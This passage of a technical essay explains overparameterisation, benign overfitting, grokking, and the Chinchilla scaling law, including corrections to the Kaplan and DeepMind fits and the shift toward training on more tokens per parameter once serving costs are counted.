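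Benign overfitting has strict conditions. The weak variances must be small enough in total not to swamp the signal, yet spread over enough directions to dilute the noise. When the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and fixed variances that decline as a power of their rank, benign overfitting is possible only with an exponent of exactly 1 and a logarithmic correction. A much wider range works in a large but finite number of dimensions. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) adds that the answer can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data when the fit minimises a measure of size other than the sum of squares. Whether overfitting is harmless therefore depends on both the data and the training method, so the parameter count alone is not enough to tell.

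### Grokking

In some small neural networks, weight decay seems to determine which of two different methods the network uses to solve the task, whereas a penalty on large coefficients in regression selects from fits that vary continuously.

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and held back part of each table as a test. In one run, the network got nearly all its training answers right within about a thousand updates but did no better than chance on the held-back ones. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after roughly a thousand times as many updates. Of the changes they tried, weight decay was among the most effective at reducing the amount of data the network needed to generalise.

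A model that could memorise its data may still generalise because a general rule can take less storage than memorised answers. A full table of addition modulo 97 has 9,409 entries. At 6.6 bits per answer, memorising half of it takes about 31,000 bits, which would occupy about 40,000 parameters at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured in their small transformers. Doubling the training set would double this storage, while a rule for addition takes the same storage however many sums the training set contains. Once the network answers every training example correctly, the loss changes the parameters little, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. The rule gives equally confident answers with less total weight, so the network can lower its weight penalty by relying more on the rule and less on the memorised answers.

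Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The network represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation. This mechanism was already forming while test accuracy was still flat, and accuracy rose suddenly when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

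Grokking is therefore a clear case of a network memorising its training data and then generalising anyway. But modular addition suits grokking unusually well, because one short rule covers the whole table and the data has no noise. A language model has to learn some rules like this, such as how plurals work, but also a great many facts that follow from no rule.

### Is any of this special to neural networks?

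Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the way deep networks generalise is less mysterious, and less particular to them, than it seems. He writes that simple models also show benign overfitting and double descent, and can also do well with very many parameters, and that theories several decades old describe all of this. His central idea is the *soft inductive bias*, in which the designer lets a model represent almost anything but builds in a preference for simpler solutions.

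Wilson's running example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, because using the higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are complicated, the fit uses the higher powers. Wilson compared a second-degree polynomial, a fifteenth-degree polynomial without the penalty and a fifteenth-degree polynomial with it, on three problems of varying complexity and at a range of sample sizes. The penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better throughout. A polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty gives sensible fits to structured data and can still fit pure noise exactly.

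Grading the penalty matters. When one penalty applied to all features and later features carried less signal, Hastie and colleagues found that even a tuned model did best at about one parameter per sample. Wilson makes a similar point about a textbook result in which Bayesian model comparison favours a polynomial of intermediate degree. He attributes that result to a prior that treats all the coefficients alike. With a better prior, the comparison could favour a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree.

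He also offers a formal guarantee. For n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where C is the size in bits of the trained model after compression, and error is a rate between 0 and 1. The number of parameters does not appear. With 100 million examples, a model that compresses to a million bits can have an error rate at most about 6 percentage points above its training error, whether it has a million parameters or a billion. If it compresses only to 100 million bits, the margin is 59 points. On this account, the ratio that matters is examples per bit of compressed model.

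This guarantee explains well why unused capacity is harmless, but it is less useful when a model has memorised noise. A network that has fitted CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels needs about 1.1 bits per image just to reproduce the wrong labels, and the formula then guarantees only that its error rate is no more than about 61%. In practice, such networks do far better. The guarantee also applies to a model after training, and does not predict which model sizes or training methods will produce a compressible one.

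Other researchers accept the simple examples but doubt how widely they apply. Hastie and colleagues note that the link between linear regression and neural networks is firm only in the *lazy* regime, where the parameters barely move from their starting values. Real networks learn their own features, which could considerably change how an exact fit behaves. Zhao (2026) similarly cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network converges without explaining feature learning. Wilson himself lists feature learning among the ways deep networks really are distinctive.

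*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) questions whether double descent matters in practice. It points out that the curve appears when researchers measure complexity by counting parameters, which may be a poor measure for nonlinear models. It also says that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models scale, perhaps because ordinary training practices such as early stopping remove it. Still, it credits the phenomenon with prompting useful new methods and a rethink of basic principles. This seems fair, because double descent is good evidence that parameter counts mislead, even though it is a poor guide to what happens in a well-run training programme.

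### Where language models differ

The images in CIFAR-10 determine nearly all of the labels, and Nakkiran and colleagues had to add wrong labels to get a strong peak. Text is already noisy. The fits by Kim and colleagues suggest that the loss for web text would level off at about 1.9 nats with unlimited data. If so, even an ideal predictor typically gives the actual next token a probability of only about 15%. To fit a corpus exactly, a model would have to assign a probability near 1 to millions of tokens that the writers could easily have chosen differently.

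Language models are also scored more harshly than image classifiers. A classifier that has memorised some noise loses no accuracy on a new image as long as it still ranks the right class first. Cross-entropy loss depends on the probability the model gives to the correct token. A model that has grown overconfident and gives 0.1% to a token that deserved 15% has a loss of 6.9 nats on that token instead of 1.9. A language model's validation loss can therefore rise while its top guesses stay about as accurate as before. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem, which concerns squared error, does not rule this out.

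Most language models also stop well short of an exact fit. By the storage estimates above, GPT-3 and Chinchilla are both below the interpolation threshold, where a larger model does better for the usual reason, lower bias. Belkin and colleagues made the same point about image classifiers. Fitting a data set with a million examples and a thousand classes exactly might need a billion parameters, more than many networks had at the time, so the old U-shaped curve described them better.

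The Stanford model is a harder case, because it had the capacity to memorise its data. But Kim and colleagues chose its epoch count and weight decay to give the lowest validation loss, and the peak tends to vanish under careful stopping and strong regularisation. Its success therefore supports the theory of tuned penalties much more than the idea that a model should continue past the peak. Their experiments stop at 1.4 billion parameters, so they don't show whether loss under the usual weight decay would have fallen again at a much larger size.

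The theorems rest on assumptions that don't hold for transformers. They treat the features as fixed, but a transformer learns its features. They also treat samples as independent, but neighbouring tokens come from the same sentence, and in a second epoch the model sees text that has already shaped its parameters. Plain gradient descent leads to the shortest fit in regression, but developers usually train language models with Adam or one of its variants, which rescale the update for each parameter and may not favour the same solution. Bartlett and colleagues call extending their result to deep networks an important open problem.

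In the regression example, the best penalty can be calculated in advance from the strength of the signal and the variance of the noise. The theorems don't cover a transformer trained repeatedly on the same corpus, and nobody has an equivalent formula for one, so Kim and colleagues had to search for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and epoch count separately at each model size.

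## The best ratio for a fixed amount of computation

There is a good formula for the simpler case, in which text is plentiful and the model reads each token once. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it at DeepMind in 2022, and researchers usually call it the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on new text, and the five letters other than N and D are constants estimated from training runs.

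E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss from having too few parameters, and even endless training would not remove it. The data term, B/D^β, is the loss from training on a limited amount of text.

The loss of any trained model is exactly the ideal loss, plus the gap between the ideal predictor and the best possible transformer with N parameters, plus the gap between that transformer and the one training produced. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the first gap depends only on N and the second only on the number of training tokens, D, and that each shrinks as a power of that number. Theory for simple cases suggests exponents of about one half, but the fitted ones are closer to one third.

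Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law after finding problems with DeepMind's own fit, and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, doubling the parameters reduces the size term by 21%, and doubling the tokens reduces the data term by 22%. Halving either term takes roughly seven times the parameters or tokens it depends on.

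### Deriving the best split

Training takes about C = 6ND operations. If C is fixed, choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N), and the law becomes a function of N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives the condition for the best split:

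αA/N^α = βB/D^β

With computation fixed, a model with 1% more parameters must train on 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters make the size term about α% smaller, and the smaller number of tokens makes the data term about β% larger. At the best split between parameters and tokens, these two changes cancel.

Solving for N gives

N = [αA/(βB)]^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

If α = β, the condition reduces to A/N^α = B/D^α, and so

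D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

The best ratio does not depend on C, so the best N and the best D both grow as the square root of C. The refitted exponents are slightly unequal, however, so the best ratio falls from about 22 at 10²¹ operations to about 18 at 6 × 10²³.

The best ratio is sensitive to the constants A and B. With both exponents at one third, a best ratio of 20 means that B is 2.7 times A. A change in the corpus or the training method that cut B by 10% and left A unchanged would lower the best ratio to 14.6. The best ratio of 20 is therefore specific to a particular combination of text, architecture and training method.

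### An example at Chinchilla's budget

The table gives the loss that the refitted law predicts for four ways of spending Chinchilla's 5.88 × 10²³ training operations.

| Model size | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the best | 18 billion | 5.4 trillion | 294 | 0.130 | 0.046 | 1.993 |
| Best | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 0.080 | 0.076 | 1.974 |
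| Twice the best | 146 billion | 670 billion | 4.6 | 0.063 | 0.098 | 1.979 |
| Four times the best | 292 billion | 340 billion | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.127 | 1.994 |

A model four times the best size has a loss 0.02 nats per token higher than the best model. This lowers the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 13.6%. Over 100 tokens, the best model gives the true text a probability about seven times as high.

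The waste looks larger when measured in computation. For well-split models, the loss above E falls only as C^−0.178, so small improvements take a lot of computation. A model with the best split could reach a loss of 1.994 with about 3.0 × 10²³ operations, so the oversized model wastes about half its computation. A model twice the best size has a loss only 0.005 nats higher and wastes about 16% of its computation.

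*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the curve of loss against model size flattens around its minimum as the budget grows. This follows from the law, because a larger budget shrinks both terms. At 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, the smallest budget in Meta's experiments, the same fourfold error would raise the loss by about 0.15 nats instead of 0.02. About half the computation is wasted in both cases.

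### Why the valley is not caused by overfitting

With a fixed computation budget, loss falls and then rises as model size increases, much like the textbook U-shaped curve. This makes it easy to attribute the rise to overfitting. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a particle physics paper, explains it this way, saying that overparameterised models begin to overfit, and cites language models as another example.

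This explanation is wrong for language models. In the Chinchilla law, increasing N always lowers the loss if D stays fixed. The loss rises on the right of the valley only because a larger model needs more computation per token, so the same amount of computation processes fewer tokens.

The oversized models also had a high training loss, which is further evidence that they were not overfitting, since overfitting lowers training loss. Hoffmann and colleagues measured this loss on each batch of text as it came up in training. Nearly all of that text was new to the model, so the loss was as fair a test as it would have been on held-out text.

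*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares model size to a telescope's aperture and the amount of data to its exposure time. A wide aperture with a short exposure gives a grainy picture, and a narrow one with a long exposure gives a clean picture without fine detail. A grainy picture needs a longer exposure, and a narrower aperture would not help.

### How DeepMind estimated the best split

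Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. They estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the best model size for a given amount of computation in three ways. In the first, the researchers trained each model size with four planned run lengths, used the full training curves to find the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of computation, and fitted a trend through those models. In the second, they set nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving each just enough tokens to use up the budget, then fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best size. In the third, they fitted the Chinchilla law to the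 final losses of all these runs.

They then extrapolated to the amount of computation used to train Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. DeepMind had put that amount at 5.76 × 10²³ operations.

| Method | Best N grows as | Best D grows as | Best N at Gopher's budget | Tokens at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
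| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Fitting the law | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion |

All three methods imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most extra computation to make the model larger. The training-curve and fixed-budget methods imply about 22 tokens per parameter. The fitted law implies about 60, but Besiroglu and colleagues found that fit faulty, and their own fit gives about 20.

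The result did not depend much on the kind of text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget experiment and found an exponent for N of 0.50 on C4, a filtered web corpus, and 0.53 on code. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), using the same approach on 323 data points, found 0.52 for N and 0.48 for D.

Gopher's budget was nearly 200 times the largest in the fixed-budget experiments. The best model size grew somewhat more slowly at high budgets, so the extrapolation could still overestimate the best size for Gopher's budget. DeepMind therefore needed to test the prediction by training a model with that full budget.

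### Chinchilla against Gopher

That test was Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and read nearly five times as much text. The table gives percentage scores.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 74.5 | 77.4 |
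| Natural Questions, facts recalled from memory | 28.2 | 35.5 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. DeepMind also tested both models on 19 parts of the Pile, a varied text collection, and Chinchilla had a lower loss on all of them. Chinchilla takes about a quarter as much computation to run as Gopher.

By the storage estimates, Gopher could store four times as many facts as Chinchilla, but it recalled fewer on Natural Questions. This makes sense if models need to see a fact many times before they store it reliably, as the experiments on invented biographies found. Gopher's training probably left much of its capacity unused.

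The comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratio, because DeepMind changed several other things. It trained Chinchilla with AdamW, a variant of the Adam update rule it had used for Gopher, and kept a more precise copy of the parameters. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested these two changes on a model of 680 million parameters, the new setup clearly did better. The tokenizer and the mix of text also differed slightly, and Chinchilla took 17% more computation by the 6ND formula.

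A rough calculation suggests that these differences mattered. The refitted law predicts that Chinchilla's loss is about 0.026 nats below Gopher's. On WikiText-103, a test made of Wikipedia articles, the gap was 0.079 nats, with a perplexity of 7.16 for Chinchilla and 7.75 for Gopher. The law describes a different mix of text, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla may have seen more of the test passages in training because it was trained on far more text. Even so, the ratio may explain only part of Chinchilla's lead. The smaller experiments, which varied size and data under one setup, are better evidence for the rule.

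### Undertrained models

Researchers call a model undertrained if it is larger than the compute-optimal size for its data. The table applies the refitted law to the large models of 2020 to 2022 to show how undertrained they were. The last column gives the share of each model's computation that a model with the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters would need to reach the same loss.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Computation needed |
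|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 61% |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.137 | 34% |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 100% |

These figures are extrapolated from models of at most 16 billion parameters, and they are least certain at the bottom of the range. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five small runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar budgets, a gap they could not explain. The law may therefore understate the waste at very low ratios.

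About 70% of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from the data term, so the model was limited mainly by too little training text. It shows little sign of overfitting. Brown and colleagues attribute most of the small gap between its training and validation loss to the validation text being harder. They knowingly accepted "a small amount of overfitting" by repeating their better sources.

GPT-3 and Gopher still worked well because extra parameters helped them even when the text stayed the same. One of the smaller GPT-3 models had 13 billion parameters and was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is 23 tokens per parameter and close to the best ratio for the computation used to train it. The law predicts that its loss is about 0.09 nats higher than GPT-3's. GPT-3 took 13 times as much computation to train, and OpenAI could have used that computation to improve the loss more by training a model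 smaller than GPT-3 on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model of GPT-3's size would need around 4 trillion tokens to have the best ratio.

### Every token must be new

The law treats each of the D tokens as new to the model. This was nearly true in DeepMind's experiments. Even Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, went through its largest source only 1.24 times and Wikipedia, about 1% of its training text, 3.4 times. It went through the other sources less than once. Repeats made up about 9% of its training tokens, and the smaller models that DeepMind used to fit the law were trained on far fewer repeats.

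The assumption fails when a developer runs out of new text. The largest Stanford model processed 1.6 billion tokens in its best run, counting repeats. For that many new tokens, the refitted law predicts a loss of about 3.0, well below the 3.47 given by Kim and colleagues' curve. The comparison is rough, because the text and tokenizer differ and the law's constants come from longer runs, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if a model learns less from a repeated token than from a new one. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found the same kind of error, which grew with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique text.

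Rereading also undermines the argument that oversized models are not overfitted. On a second pass, the model has already adjusted its parameters to each token, so its training loss no longer measures how well it predicts unseen text. A model that has seen one token per parameter is undertrained, and it may also be overfitted if it reached that count by reading a small corpus many times.

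## How firmly the twenty-to-one figure is known

Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra computation into parameters because, in the law they fitted at OpenAI in 2020, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is the computation. With ten times the computation, the best model has 5.4 times the parameters but is trained on only 1.9 times the tokens, so the best number of tokens per parameter falls by a factor of 2.9 instead of staying about the same.

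A power law appears as a straight line on a log-log plot, as Weng (2026) notes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, and its exponent, such as 0.73, is the slope of that line. Kaplan and colleagues drew such a line through the best model size at each of many levels of computation. A mistake that affects models of every size equally shifts the line without changing its slope, but one that mostly affects small models changes the slope, and the resulting error grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Over a thousandfold increase in computation, a slope of 0.73 gives a best model almost five times as large as a slope of 0.5 does.

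### The embedding table

Pearce and Song (2024) attribute much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the embedding table out of their parameter counts. The table makes up a much larger share of the parameters in a small model than in a large one.

The table has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The length of each row is the model's width, so the table grows in proportion to the width. The rest of the model grows roughly as the cube of the width if the number of layers increases in proportion. With GPT-3's vocabulary, a model of width 256 with 6 layers has 4.7 million parameters outside the table and 12.9 million in it. A model of width 1,024 with 24 layers has 302 million outside the table and 51 million in it. The total is 20 times larger, but the part that Kaplan and colleagues counted is 64 times larger.

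If the best total size grows as the square root of computation, the two models are best at amounts of computation that differ by a factor of about 400. A researcher who counts only the parameters outside the embedding table would then measure a slope of 0.69 instead of 0.5. Pearce and Song also got a slope close to Kaplan's when they simulated the Chinchilla study under Kaplan's conditions. The bias shrinks in larger models because the embedding table holds a smaller share of their parameters, well under 1% in GPT-3.

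### Repairing Kaplan's experiment step by step

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed the suspected causes one by one. They did more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus. The last column shows how far the best ratio varied between their smallest and largest budgets.

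| Set-up | Exponent for N | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened as well | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the model's final list of numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when counting operations, which made the count about 10% too low for the larger models and 90% too low for the smallest, so small models seemed to need much less compute than they did. This explanation overlaps with Pearce and Song's, because Kaplan's models used a single table for both the embedding and the output layer.

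Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model 3,000 warm-up updates of 524,288 tokens each, or 1.57 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, the best run used about that much text in total, or less. Only a small model could process enough text to finish the warm-up, so small budgets seemed to favour tiny models trained on many tokens. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

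Because each update used half a million tokens, small runs also had only a few hundred updates each, which was probably too few. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this and corrected for it afterwards, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size (the tokens per update), the learning rate and one setting of the AdamW optimiser separately for each model size.

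The apparent effect of each repair depends on the order in which the repairs are made, so the table does not establish how much of the change each cause accounts for. Porian and colleagues also used a newer, Llama-style set-up that matched Kaplan's on the main settings but not on all of them. But the agreement at both ends of the sequence is close, and they obtained much the same sequence on a second corpus, OpenWebText2. The repairs lowered the loss of small models a good deal and that of large ones only slightly, which changed the slope of the fitted line.

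### Was there a bug?

DeepMind's explanation was that Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for every run, however short. In July 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimisation at OpenAI at the time, gave a version of this explanation in a blog post, "Scaling Laws, Honestly", and called the problem a bug. According to *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a sensational news article from Wallstreetcn, Almeida argues that Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same budget of about 130 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate smoothly to zero by the end. A model stops improving when the learning rate reaches zero, even if it could still learn more, so its curve flattens as if more text wouldn't help.

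Almeida is right that more text would still have helped these models. By the refitted Chinchilla law, training on 131 billion tokens leaves a data term of about 0.18 nats for a model of any size. The claim that the larger models had too little text for their size is weaker, because a model of 900 million parameters would get about 146 tokens per parameter, seven times the ratio of twenty.

The learning-rate schedule also does not explain the exponent. In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the best run at each budget used at most 10 billion tokens. By that point, a schedule that decays over 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%, so it could hardly have flattened those curves. Matching the decay to each run lowered the loss substantially but moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final set-up reached 0.50 with no decay.

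*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a reply to the press coverage, draws the same conclusion from the replications. It adds that Almeida admits having missed the problem too, and asks only for a corrective note on the original paper. According to the press article's headline, a vast amount of computing was wasted. Under the refitted law, GPT-3 wasted about two fifths of its computation because it was too large.

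### The faulty fit in the Chinchilla paper

DeepMind's paper also had an error, in the fitted law that implied about 60 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found the cause. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published scatter plot, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot to an accuracy of about 0.01.

They found that DeepMind's fitting program minimised the average misfit across runs instead of the total. The average was so small that the program stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. Stopping early also made the error bars implausibly narrow. The paper gave the exponent for N as between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have taken about 600,000 training runs. They also found that the published text rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100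 billion tokens.

The last column of the table applies the formula for the best split to each set of coefficients at Chinchilla's budget.

| Coefficients | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 93 |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 18 |

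Besiroglu and colleagues say that DeepMind's fit recommends about 70 tokens per parameter and that their own recommends about 20. Rounding alone moves the answer from 59 to 93. They report that other researchers had already used DeepMind's faulty coefficients in work on serving costs, carbon emissions and whether text would run out. Some of that work came from their own institute, Epoch AI.

The correction strengthened the case for twenty tokens per parameter, because all three of DeepMind's methods now agree. The coefficients are still poorly known, and the standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of B itself. The best ratio is known much more precisely, because an error in B comes with an error in β that offsets it.

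### Why runs at one ratio cannot find the best ratio

That trade-off between coefficients becomes much worse in experiments that keep the ratio fixed. Suppose every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. Whenever the model doubles in size, so does its training text, and the loss falls for both reasons at once. If α and β are equal, the law becomes

L = E + (A + B/20^α) / N^α

and the runs determine only the sum in brackets. Any A and B with the same sum fit equally well. The table shows three such pairs, with both exponents set to one third, and the loss above E that each pair predicts for a model with a billion parameters.

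| A | B | At 2 tokens per parameter | At 20 | At 200 | Best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,171 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1,280 |
| 500 | 1,357 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 20 |
| 800 | 543 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.3 |

Cerebras-GPT is a family of models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained at 20 tokens per parameter. Its developers fitted only loss against computation, which is legitimate, but the smoothness of that curve is no evidence that 20 is the best ratio. However many models are trained at a single ratio, they can't show whether another ratio would be better.

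Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, measure how serious the problem is when the exponents are close but not equal. They use a condition number, which compares how well the data determine the best-known and worst-known combinations of A and B. At a condition number of 100, the error on the worst-known combination is ten times the error on the best-known one. When all runs share the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the condition number grows as one over the square of the gap between α and β. The gap is about 0.06 in DeepMind's fit and 0.018 in the refit, so the condition number is about ten times larger if the refit is right.

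They also trained about 1,900 small models, of 5 million to 77 million parameters, to see whether the design of an experiment affects its predictions. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other crossed 10 model sizes with 12 amounts of text, so the ratio varied from about 0.2 to 55. They fitted four kinds of scaling law to the results of each design, on five collections of text, and compared the predictions for models that neither design included.

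The varied design predicted better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with a typical error of 0.156 nats against 0.237. The comparisons are far from independent, because they come from refitting the same trained models from 30 different starting points. The varied design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations of text, law and epoch. Some of its advantage may come simply from covering a wider range of ratios. On test models just beyond the fixed ratios, it predicted better in 72.1% of comparisons, and in about half on two of the five text collections.

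Kricheli and colleagues then tested published experiments by calculating, from the ratios each one used and a rough value for β, whether the condition number would stay below 100. Of the 24 designs they could reconstruct, 13 failed, three of them because they used a single ratio. Most of the other ten missed the threshold by less than a factor of four, so their fits are still of some use but only weakly determine the split between size and data. Twenty runs divided between ratios of 20 and 400 would pass.

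DeepMind's 2022 runs had between 0.04 and 341 tokens per parameter, so the figure of twenty does not suffer from too narrow a range of ratios, although many later laws fitted to narrower experiments may. It is less clear how much this matters for large models. Kricheli and colleagues collected 984 finished runs from five public releases, many of them much larger than their own, and there the varied designs did better in only 47% of comparisons with fixed-ratio designs of equal size. Varied designs can also give a poor answer at small scale. On Wikipedia text, the best model size grew as C^0.36 according to the fixed-ratio runs and as C^0.68 according to the varied ones, and neither exponent is near 0.5.

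### How much precision matters

The loss curve is so flat near its minimum that a developer can miss the best ratio by a factor of two and waste little computation. At Chinchilla's budget, any ratio from 10 to 40 tokens per parameter wastes at most about 5%.

The same flatness makes the best ratio hard to measure. At DeepMind's smallest budget, the refitted law predicts that training at twice the best ratio raises the loss by 0.009 nats, which is about as precisely as Besiroglu and colleagues could read a loss from the plot. Data like these from a single budget therefore can't locate the minimum to within a factor of two. That requires the trend across many budgets, which must then be extrapolated. Besiroglu and colleagues' standard error on the exponent for N is 0.018. If twenty is right at 10²¹ operations, an error of twice that size would put the best ratio anywhere from 13 to 32 at Chinchilla's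 budget, and from 9 to 46 at 10²⁶ operations.

Experiments with different code, text and methods have given similar ratios. DeepMind's direct comparisons gave about 22 tokens per parameter, and the refit gave about 18 to 22. The tuned runs of Porian and colleagues, with compute budgets more than 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, gave 14 to 16 on RefinedWeb and 11 to 22 on OpenWebText2. For ordinary training on fresh web text, a broad optimum between ten and a few tens of tokens per parameter is one of the best-established findings in this field.

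The best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the training recipe. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, the architecture and the text stayed the same while the best ratio at one end of the budget range fell from 1,536 to 16. Part of that drop came from correcting faulty counting, but shortening the warm-up alone lowered the ratio from 232 to 50. The higher ratio was the better choice for anyone training with the longer warm-up, but a developer who improves the recipe has to measure the ratio again.

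The best ratio also depends on the quality of the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, which found that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion, but that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data. The formula predicts this if cleaner text shrinks the data term more than the size term. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that the papers disagree about the best ratio, and that the fitted law depends heavily on choices such as which runs to include. Most of the papers leave out details that another group would need to repeat the fit.

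All of these figures also assume that the developer can get more text. Under the rule of twenty, the best model for 5 trillion tokens has 250 billion parameters, however much computation is available. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) uses a law that allows for training on the same text more than once, and under that law the best model size for 5 trillion tokens keeps growing as computation increases.

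## Why models in use are trained on far more tokens per parameter

The optimum of about twenty tokens per parameter is based only on the computation used for training. A company that sells access to a model also pays for every token the model processes or generates for its customers, and that cost rises with the number of parameters, not with the length of training. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save computation overall by training a smaller model on more text.

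### Adding the cost of serving

Let I be the number of tokens a model will process for its users over its lifetime. Each takes about 2N operations, so training and serving together take

6ND + 2NI

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) looked for the N and D that minimise this total while reaching a chosen loss under the Chinchilla law. They assume that the developer can estimate demand before training, and that demand depends on the model's loss, not its size.

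Serving changes the condition for the best split in one place. A model with 1% more parameters costs 1% more to train and 1% more to serve, but cutting the text by 1% saves only on training. Let f be the share of lifetime computation that goes into training, which is 3D/(3D + I). To keep the total constant, the developer has to cut the text by 1/f per cent for each 1% of extra parameters, and the best split becomes

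βB/D^β = f × αA/N^α

With no users, f is 1 and this is the old condition. If the two exponents are equal, the best ratio is the training-only ratio multiplied by (1/f)^(1/α). With exponents of 0.35 and a training-only ratio of 20, the best ratio is about 145 when training takes half the lifetime computation, and about 1,050 when it takes a quarter. Because f depends on D, the best ratio has no closed formula, and Sardana and colleagues solved for it numerically.

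In their main example, a developer expects to serve 2 trillion tokens and wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model whose split between parameters and training tokens is best when only training computation is counted. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to the same loss takes more computation, but the total for training and serving is 17% lower. The first two rows of the table reproduce this example, to within rounding, using DeepMind's original coefficients. The last two rows use the corrected coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues.

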